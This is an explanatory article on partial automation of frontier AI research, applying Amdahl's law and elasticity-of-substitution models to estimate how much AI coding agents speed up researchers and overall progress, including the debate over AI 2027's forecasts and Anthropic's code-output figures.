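# Partial automation and bottleneck tasks in AI research

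## How frontier AI research is done and what it means to automate part of it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. At the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, AI systems now do much of this work. They write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs, while people choose what to study and decide which results to believe. The automation is partial because some tasks have become much faster while others take as long as before. A bottleneck task is a slow task that limits total research output, however fast the other tasks become.

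I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would start an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve machines, and leave human intelligence far behind. Good had in mind a machine that surpasses people at everything. AI companies instead have systems that beat experts at some research tasks and cannot do others at all, and observers disagree about what follows. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that sees the early stages of Good's loop and another that sees a better tool, comparable to the spreadsheet. Much of the disagreement concerns Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speedup of the whole.

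### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would learn more from the same amount of computing if its training text contained fewer near-identical web pages. This example is invented, but it follows a typical research process.

The first step is to choose which question to pursue, and people do this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside the company up to August, reports that staff still set the priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) produced. The next step is to design an experiment, which includes deciding how large a model to train, which text to train it on, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. Researchers and agents share this step.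 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one demonstration in which agents designed every experiment after people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

The next step is to write code, in this example a filter that finds the duplicates and a script that trains a small model on the remaining text. AI writes most of this code, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted. The team then runs small trials, training two models a thousandth the size of the real one, one with the filter and one without. Agents can launch, monitor and repair these runs, and Anthropic judges that its model Claude already matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments.

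If the filtered model scores better, somebody still has to check whether the gain exceeds chance variation and whether the filter left in text that resembles the test questions. Agents help draw charts and find patterns across runs, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes, while researchers decide which results to trust. Even a real gain in a small model may disappear in a large one, so the team repeats the comparison at larger sizes, each needing more computing power than the last. Agents can run these tests too, but people decide whether the idea justifies the computing power.

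If the filter survives testing, it goes into the final training run along with the other improvements the company has accepted since its last model. This stage is nearly all computation, while engineers and agents watch for failures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such runs can take three months or more. Finally, the company tests the model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and looks for unsafe behaviour. AI models grade many of the answers, and people decide whether to deploy the model.

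Real projects constantly return to earlier steps, and most of the steps assigned to agents above still need some human attention. At OpenAI, when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once in over half of them. The company also says that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can hold up the rest. For example, even a perfect filter doesn't help if a bug spoils the large-scale test. The process also requires other work that accounts of research automation rarely mention, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and managing hardware.

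### What goes in and what comes out

This process has five inputs. The first is human researchers, of whom the frontier companies employ thousands. The second is data, which includes the text, demonstrations and practice tasks from which models learn. The other three are different uses of computing power, or compute. Companies use experiment compute to train and test the trial models, training compute for the final training run, and inference compute to run finished AI systems. When those systems do research, inference compute becomes a source of labour.

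OpenAI's use of AI agents in research has grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of inference a day at the company's public prices. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, which may produce more or less than a person does in a day, so the ratio does not show that AI does three quarters of the research.

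Labour and experiment compute depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it.

The main output used to measure the speed of research is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that in January a company needs 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model to a certain benchmark score, and by mid-May better methods reach the same score with 5 × 10²⁴. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues take this to be roughly the real pace, a doubling every 4.5 months from software improvements alone. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or about 6.3, in a year, so the January result would need 1.6 × 10²⁴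 operations the following January.

A company can use the efficiency gain to train a model of the same quality with less compute, or it can use the full 10²⁵ operations to train a stronger one. The stronger model is about as good as one trained with the old methods using 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

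The measure has gaps. Some improvements show their full value only in large training runs, so the size of an efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and small ones at low compute. There is also no settled way to weigh doing old tasks more efficiently against doing tasks that no earlier model could do. Chan and colleagues call that uncertainty frustrating but leave it out of their analysis, as most modellers have to.

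### The feedback loop

The model that benefits from the invented filter will write the code and run the trials for the next model. If it does this work better than its predecessor did, the next improvement should arrive sooner. This is the feedback loop in which better AI improves AI research, and that research produces better AI.

Efficiency gains feed back into AI research in two ways, both of which increase the effective workforce without hiring anyone. If a model of a given ability takes less compute to run, the same inference compute can support more AI researchers. If it takes less compute to train, the same training compute can produce more capable ones. Labs can also use software improvements almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

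Chan and colleagues estimate that such a workforce could reach about twenty million researchers using OpenAI's inference compute alone. That compute can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives twenty million, but the number of tokens per day of work is uncertain, so the estimate ranges from two million to two hundred million. The estimate assumes AI systems that match top human researchers at today's running costs, and it doesn't account for whether they would have enough experiment compute to test their ideas.

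Similar feedback has long existed in chip design, where better chips power the tools that engineers use to design new ones. But engineers still did most of the designing, which kept the loop weak. In AI research, the loop's strength depends on how much of the work of producing the next model is done by the current one. A strong enough loop would make acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held fixed. A weaker loop would still speed up progress, but those inputs would have to keep growing to sustain the acceleration.

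### Automated share, researcher uplift and overall speedup

Public discussion often runs together three numbers that answer different questions.

The automated share is the fraction of pre-AI research time spent on tasks that AI now does. Most published shares measure something else. Anthropic has reported that AI wrote over 80% of its code in May 2026, and also that AI completed 26% of its R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The figures differ because the first counts code and the second counts work done autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track the extent of AI-led R&D, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks the work of a frontier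 company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. This is far more detailed than counting code, but a simple count of tasks gives a ten-minute task the same weight as one that takes a month.

The definition refers to pre-AI time because once AI takes over a task, people spend their hours on whatever remains. A survey of how researchers spend their time today would therefore show them busy with tasks that AI cannot do, however much it had automated.

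Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a human researcher's effective output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares an uplift of ten to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Having ten times as many staff would achieve less, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. Output volume is also a poor measure of uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. In the following quarter, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the code figure overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four.

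The overall speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, taking into account compute and other inputs. It can be far smaller than the researcher uplift. Suppose that before AI, a researcher's typical project took 100 hours, with 80 spent on coding, running trials and making charts, and 20 on choosing the question, designing the experiment and judging the result. If AI now does the 80 hours of work in negligible time, the automated share is 80%. The project takes 20 hours instead of 100, so the researcher uplift is 5.

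The overall speedup also depends on the other inputs. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, five times the labour multiplies the pace by 5^0.55, or about 2.4. Suppose that before AI, half of the growth in capabilities came from better methods and half from larger training runs, and that training runs keep growing at their old rate. The overall speedup is then the average of 2.4 and 1, which is 1.7.

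One laboratory could truthfully report that AI does 80% of its research work, that its researchers are five times as productive, and that its progress is 70% faster. If the 80% is a share of the number of tasks, and those tasks took only half of the researchers' time, then the researchers are twice as productive and progress is about 20% faster.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and estimating the uplift behind it. Because training compute keeps its old growth rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*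 starts from different assumptions. It offers a guess that an uplift of about 5 would double progress, and disputes an estimate by Anthropic that implied something closer to 40. Because an uplift of 5 could mean a doubled pace or much less, depending on the estimate, self-reported productivity is weak evidence about the speed of the field. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted Cotra's calculation. On Cotra's reading, it found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

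### What could hold research back

How much faster research goes when AI does most of these steps, but not all, depends partly on whether the remaining 20 hours stay fixed. The arithmetic above assumes they do, but that is disputed. Toner and colleagues found that participants at a July 2025 workshop held different views of automation. In one view, the tasks that AI cannot do keep overall progress at a manageable pace. In another, faster progress soon produces AI that can do those tasks as well. Research may also keep creating new kinds of work for people as AI takes over their existing tasks. The workshop concluded that it would be hard to use evidence to decide between fast and slow forecasts in advance, because each side can explain away contrary observations as temporary.

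Tasks that resist automation could become bottlenecks, but they are only one of four obstacles that Chan and colleagues name. Another is diminishing returns, which set in as researchers exhaust the easier ideas and as additional researchers duplicate one another's efforts or find that the work does not divide well. Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training, and either may grow too slowly. Finally, some processes take time, especially long training runs, which could limit the rate of progress even if each new model were a bigger advance than the last. Chan and colleagues think automation could overcome all four obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They have only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks, and no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult or how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

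## Amdahl's law and why the speedup stays small until nearly every task is automated

The idea that a few tasks that are hard to speed up can limit a whole process comes from computer design. In the 1960s, some engineers believed that single processors had reached their limits and that faster computing would come from linking many of them together. Gene Amdahl expected this approach to disappoint. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work went on "housekeeping", the management of data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so adding processors would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might reduce housekeeping by a factor of two, but very probably not by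 three, which limited the whole computer to five to seven times its sequential speed.

That range follows from the time housekeeping still takes. If housekeeping falls from 40% of the old running time to 20%, a program can run at most five times as fast, even if everything else is instantaneous. If housekeeping falls to a third of its original time, about 13% of the old running time remains, and the limit is 7.5 times.

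Later engineers turned this into a formula. Let a job take one unit of time, let p be the share of that time spent on the part that speeds up, and let s be the factor by which that part speeds up. The untouched part still takes 1−p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The speedup of the whole job is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1−p). Saylor Academy gives the example of a 20-hour program with one hour of work that cannot run in parallel. The program takes at least an hour however many processors share the other 19 hours of work, so it never runs more than 20 times as fast.

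For research, p is the automated share and s is how much faster AI makes the tasks it takes over. The formula gives these speedups:

| Automated share p | s = 10 | s = 100 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Automating the first half of the work can at most double its speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles the maximum speedup, from 50 to 100, because it halves the work left for people. The AI's speed matters more as the automated share grows. When half the work is automated, using AI that is 100 times as fast as people instead of 10 times as fast raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0. At 99%, the same improvement raises it from 9 to 50.

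Because p is a share of researchers' working time, S is the researcher uplift, and the overall speedup is smaller.

When tasks speed up by different amounts, the overall speedup is S = 1/(p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …), where pᵢ is the share of the original time spent on task i and sᵢ is that task's speedup. A task that took 1% of the original time and doesn't speed up adds 0.01 to the denominator, which keeps S below 100 however much the other tasks speed up.

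### When more of one task can make up for less of another

Applying Amdahl's law to research means assuming that every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. Under that assumption, if writing code takes almost no time, researchers write as much of it per project as before and spend the saved hours on more projects. In practice, they would probably also use more code and less thought per project. A researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of five experiments to run might run all five, if there was enough compute.

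The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, like left and right shoes, and when it is above 1, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Both comparisons come from Thomas Kwa of METR, who in July 2026 used a standard economic formula with a constant σ to estimate how much researchers gain from faster coding. Kwa assumes that researchers have a fixed number of hours and divide them in the best possible way before and after AI arrives.

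The derivation takes three steps. Let x be the output of the automated task and y the output of everything else, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Research output, also relative to its old level, is

U = [p·x^ρ + (1−p)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The automated task now takes 1/s as long per unit, so the hours have to satisfy p·x/s + (1−p)·y = 1. The split of hours that makes U largest has x/y = s^σ, and putting that back into the first equation gives

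U = [p·s^(σ−1) + (1−p)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 both exponents equal −1 and the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. The ratio x/y is then s⁰, or 1, so researchers keep producing code and everything else in the old proportions. At σ = 1 the last exponent would require dividing by zero, but U approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. In this case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, researchers divide their hours as they did before AI. At σ = 2 the formula reduces to p·s + (1−p), an ordinary weighted average of the two speeds.

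These choices matter even in a modest case. If AI takes over half of the work, so that p = 0.5, the researcher uplift is:

| σ | s = 10 | s = 100 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |

U has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. As s grows, s^(σ−1) then approaches zero and U approaches 1/(1−p)^(1/(1−σ)). Researchers soon have as much output from the automated task as they can use, so they move their hours to the slow task until they spend all their time on it, and further gains in s save no more time. At σ = 1 they never abandon the automated task. With p = 0.5, each tenfold increase in s multiplies research output by 3.2, however many came before. When σ is above 1, they move their hours towards the automated task, and the slow task stops mattering.

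The ceiling can be high even when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5 it is the square of Amdahl's, so it is 25 instead of 5 when 80% of the work is automated, and 100 instead of 10 at 90%. Getting near the ceiling takes extremely fast AI. With 90% of the work automated and s = 100, the uplift is about 28. The true σ has to be measured, and it may differ between pairs of tasks. Kwa uses Anthropic's figures on code output to estimate that it is 0.5 or more for coding and other research work.

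### Weak links in models of research

Economists arrived at a similar idea. In the same year as Amdahl's paper, William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, tend to grow. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this to automation. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

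Their model describes research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with σ below 1. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest input limits total output. A single jump in the automated share gives research a one-time boost, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. After that, research again depends on the number of researchers. Continuing automation raises long-run growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially even when nobody joins the field.

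Aghion and colleagues also ask when automation would make growth explosive, with growth rates rising without limit. Partial automation isn't enough when σ is below 1, because human labour remains the scarce input, but it can be enough when σ equals 1. In one of their examples of the latter case, machines do half of the tasks in research and half in goods production, and growth explodes if new ideas raise output strongly enough.

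In their account, even full automation does not remove every weak link, because a machine may be able to do a task without doing it much better than before. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains and face physical limits on how much heat they can turn into work. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers contain 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one input does not produce a proportional improvement in output. It is much weaker evidence of how tight the limit is when machines spread across most of the tasks in a field, because computers of that period did not.

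The most detailed weak-link model of research is in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) by Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the 2018 chapter. It considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. In the central case, σ = 0.5, and machines account for a third of the budget and do half of the tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at those tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90% of them, it would be 225 times as fast.

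In the model, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be at them to reach a given speedup. For progress to become ten times as fast, machines have to take over at least roughly half of the remaining human tasks, and with only half they would need to be infinitely productive. If they take over 60%, a hundredfold gain in productivity is enough, and at 80%, a tenfold gain is enough. Jones concludes that extending AI to more tasks is likely to matter more than making it extremely good at a few.

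In that paper, Jones writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ), and places Amdahl's law at θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. The formula above gives Amdahl's law at σ = 0 instead. The two differ because they make different assumptions about whether resources move between tasks. If spending on each task stays fixed, θ = −1 does produce Amdahl's figure, a speedup of 1.5 when a third of the work becomes instantaneous. If the laboratory moves its budget to where it does the most good, as Jones otherwise assumes, the same θ gives 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

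Some evidence supports the choice of σ = 0.5. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, found it below zero in all of them, and put the median field at about −1. But the study varied the people who contributed to the research, not the abilities of machines. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines. They may, but how two scientists combine their talents is not obviously a guide to how a scientist combines with a million copies of a program. Jones also expects the answer to vary by field. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development, might gain little. AI research falls between the two, since its product is software but its experiments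 use a great deal of expensive computing.

### What Amdahl's law takes for granted

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. As Justin Rattner of Intel noted beside a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, the sequential part of the work becomes negligible on larger problems, and huge numbers of processors can be very efficient. A laboratory might likewise favour projects that consist mostly of work AI does well. The list of tasks can also grow. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments that Jones cites, observes that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high, in part because new tools create new work for people.

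The values of p also depend on when they were measured. A survey of how researchers spent their time before AI reflects what was slow and expensive then, and the kind of research a company does may have changed by the time AI takes over those tasks. If each new model needs more testing, more specialised data or more expert advice than the last, a laboratory could automate 95% of the old work and find that the remaining 5% takes more time than it used to.

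Amdahl was less pessimistic about bottlenecks than his law's reputation suggests. He wrote of the remaining obstacles in sequential computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks". But he added that engineers had overcome one such obstacle after another, and that the right attitude was to keep the faith.

The most contested assumption in applying Amdahl's law to research is that automation makes the work faster but not better. This assumption is harmless for computer programs, which give the same answer at any speed. But a research group that chooses its experiments more wisely learns more from each one, and a formula based only on hours leaves out that gain.

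### The "bet against Amdahl's law"

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which gives the numbers behind the scenario, estimates that AI better than the best human coders would make progress in AI software 5 times as fast as people could alone. The estimate is 25 times for AI better than the best human researchers, and 250 and 2,000 times for two still more capable systems.

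The software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) replied in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such multipliers require AI to accelerate practically everything. Besides running experiments, staff building a model collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and Newman expected the list to grow. He wrote that Amdahl's law often starts to matter in practice at speedups as small as 2. If a task that takes one hour of a 2,000-hour working year stayed at its old speed, it alone would keep the total speedup below 2,000.

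Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected this objection. In the version they had heard, some task takes 10% of researchers' time, so research can never go more than ten times as fast unless AI speeds that task up. They think this is wrong because great skill at one task can make up for slowness at another. Their example is an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. Suppose carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to 2. But if the laboratory learns four times as much from each experiment the AI picks as from one a person would have picked, progress is at least four times as fast, and up to eight times as fast if choosing takes no time.

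Newman accepted that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but argued that AI research has many dissimilar parts, and that excellence in one cannot make up for every weakness in the others. Newman also thought that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire long after it could run them. The forecast answered that research judgement multiplies the value of the whole process and does not break up into many unrelated skills. It also did not expect judgement to lag far behind coding, because coding projects that last for months involve much the same vague, hard-to-check decisions.

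In the comments on the post, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each taking at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but adds nothing to the other ten, which make up at least 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with the arithmetic but disputed the premise that AI would add nothing to those ten. The AIs in the forecast are at least as good as the best people at every part of the job and work 30 times as fast. Even if they are no better than people at the ten difficult activities, they finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt argued that any remaining limit would have to come from compute, and that better judgement might make the same compute more than a hundred times as useful.

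Another commenter suggested that human research might be slow because of one task that people are particularly bad at, in which case AI that excelled at that task alone could bring an enormous speedup. The arithmetic is sound, since that single task would account for a value of p close to 1. Newman asked which task that was, and doubted that AI research contained one.

In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman later withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reaches the forecast's milestones. He wrote that he had misread the milestones, which the forecast defines by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A system with a serious gap in its abilities has not reached the milestone, so once a system does reach it, no hard-to-automate task remains to slow progress. He now questioned how long AI would take to become that general, especially at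 messy work without clear right answers, and whether such speedups are possible with nearly fixed supplies of compute, human data and expert help.

Defining the milestones by the weakest skill protects the forecast's later multipliers from Amdahl's law, but it makes the milestones harder to reach, and partial automation is the period before they are reached. Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that skill can in principle compensate for slowness, and their example shows that a task's share of researchers' time does not set a hard limit on progress. How much skill can compensate depends on the slow task. Choosing experiments better reduces the number that a laboratory has to run, but it does not shorten a safety test that every new model has to pass. It helps with gathering human data only if researchers can find a substitute for that data, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to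 ease this bottleneck.

AI has also developed in the opposite order from their example, taking over most of the coding while people still set the priorities. The forecast's first multiplier, for superhuman coders, is therefore more relevant for now. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that such AI makes coding about 100 times as fast. If coding took half of researchers' time, the overall speedup under Amdahl's law would be about 2, but they estimate 5. Their figure is higher because a laboratory with almost unlimited programming labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early, design smaller experiments and give all of its compute to one team at a time. They estimated a range for each of these effects, the largest being 1.5 to 3, multiplied the effects together to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5, which they describe as just a guess.

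## Coding as the first automated task and its effect on research output

Companies have automated coding further than any other part of AI research, and it has the best records, so it is the earliest real test of how much a process gains from partial automation. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase). By May 2026 the share was over 80%. Anthropic considers this count conservative because it can't trace every line to its author, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files that software generated automatically. Its leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put the share at 90% or more.

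Output per person also rose. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, as agents worked for longer on their own. The figure was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times that level in the second quarter of 2026. These are averages over everyone who contributed code, so the median engineer's output may have grown by less.

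Anthropic discounts the eightfold figure as a measure of productivity because a count of lines doesn't reflect the quality of the code. But the company doesn't reward staff by the line, so they have no direct reason to pad their code.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to productivity. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote closer to 50% of the code merged across the company. Greenblatt also guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code.

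Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day by hand and also has an agent write 900 lines a day for charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have made. AI now writes 90% of the code. But if a line of the agent's code is worth a twentieth of a line of the engineer's, the day's work is only 45% more valuable, and less than that if directing the agent takes time. Real figures from January 2026 show a similar gap. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that engineers wrote 70–90% of their code with Claude Code's help, yet each merged only 67% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) a day.

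### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa's July 2026 estimate starts from the amount of code rather than AI's share of it, applying the constant-elasticity formula to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. It assumes that coding took half of research time before AI (p = 0.5), which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. It also assumes that AI speeds up only coding, that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, and that researchers divide their hours to get the most research done.

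In the easiest case, σ = 1, researchers keep spending half their time on code, so the whole increase must come from faster coding, and s = 8. The researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

For other values of σ, the hours spent on coding change, and outsiders know neither the new hours nor s. But they do know the product of the two. If M is the factor by which code output rose, the formula implies

M = s^σ / U^(σ−1)

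Setting M to 8 leaves one possible value of s for each σ, and so one value of the uplift U:

| σ | Speedup of coding per hour (s) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns offset each other. At σ = 0.5, extra code is of limited use without extra thought, so researchers cut their coding hours to about a third and spend the time saved on the rest of their research. If they still produce eight times as much code, each hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive. At σ = 2, code substitutes well for thought, so researchers spend most of their week coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output.

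A strict bottleneck can't produce these figures. Under Amdahl's law (σ = 0), with half of the work automated, researchers could finish at most twice as much research, so they would need at most twice as much code and have no use for eight times as much.

Kwa uses the same calculation to estimate that σ is at least 0.5. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up 3.5% of researchers' time, a share Kwa finds implausibly low. That judgement depends on what counts as coding. One employee quoted by Anthropic had personally written no code for about five months, so any time that person still spent on coding went to directing and checking agents.

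The agreement between the three rows is also partly luck. Kwa shows that small changes in σ have no effect on the uplift when M is e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5, 5.5 or 8.5 for the three values of σ. As agents write more code, this method will become less informative unless somebody measures σ.

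The assumed share of research time spent on coding already matters much more. Kwa has substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it at one half throughout. At σ = 1, a share of 30% would lower the uplift to 1.9, and a share of 70% would raise it to 4.3.

### Whether the new code is worth as much as the old

The inference depends on the assumption that a line of code contributes as much to research in 2026 as it did in 2024. Kwa lists several reasons to doubt this.

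AI may write longer code for the same function. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy. If that estimate applied to Anthropic, the true rise in its code output would be 4.4 times.

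AI probably also speeds up easy code more than hard code. Anthropic's interviews with its engineers support this, since the engineers tended to give AI work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to check. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that complement each other, and assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on the rest. If the two parts took equal time before AI, low-stakes code is now 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, and the uplift is 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits Kwa considers plausible. Also correcting for longer code lowers the range to 1.84–2.08.

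Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two in the growth of output. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and output has more than tripled since then. To explain that growth, newer models would have to write far wordier code than the ones they replaced, and Kwa says they don't. Kwa concedes that this argument has a weakness, because once coding is fast enough, researchers may stop reading the code, and then nobody trims it.

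Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include charting the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely redoing a project's statistics for one sanity check. In a larger example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but before AI nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of work overstates their value.

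The formula already accounts for some of this, because when σ is below 1, the contribution of each additional line falls quickly. Such code also has a minimum value if people use their time sensibly. Kwa estimates that most people at METR produce it less than 25 times as fast as they write code by hand. If they spend an hour on it when they could have written important code by hand, they must think it is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much per unit of work.

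Kwa notes that writing code with agents is often more fun than writing it used to be, and researchers may do more of it than their projects need. This is the most serious objection to the method, because the estimate of σ comes entirely from how researchers appear to divide their time. Kwa concludes that thought can't be a strict bottleneck because researchers produce eight times as much code, but line counts can't rule out that thought is a strict bottleneck and most of the new code is of little use.

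Others at METR think Kwa puts too much weight on one figure. Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks no single measure will give the full picture in the early days of AI-assisted research. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, "and then the argument falls apart". By Kwa's simplest formula, 2.5 times the code gives an uplift of about 1.6. Greenblatt had reached nearly the same number in April 2026. The best guess in Redwood Research's discussion of Anthropic's staff survey was 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though with low confidence.

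Rush also questions which population the eightfold average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and the makeup of that group can change. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, largely answer this point by following the same employees over time and finding that output rose as each person adopted new AI tools.

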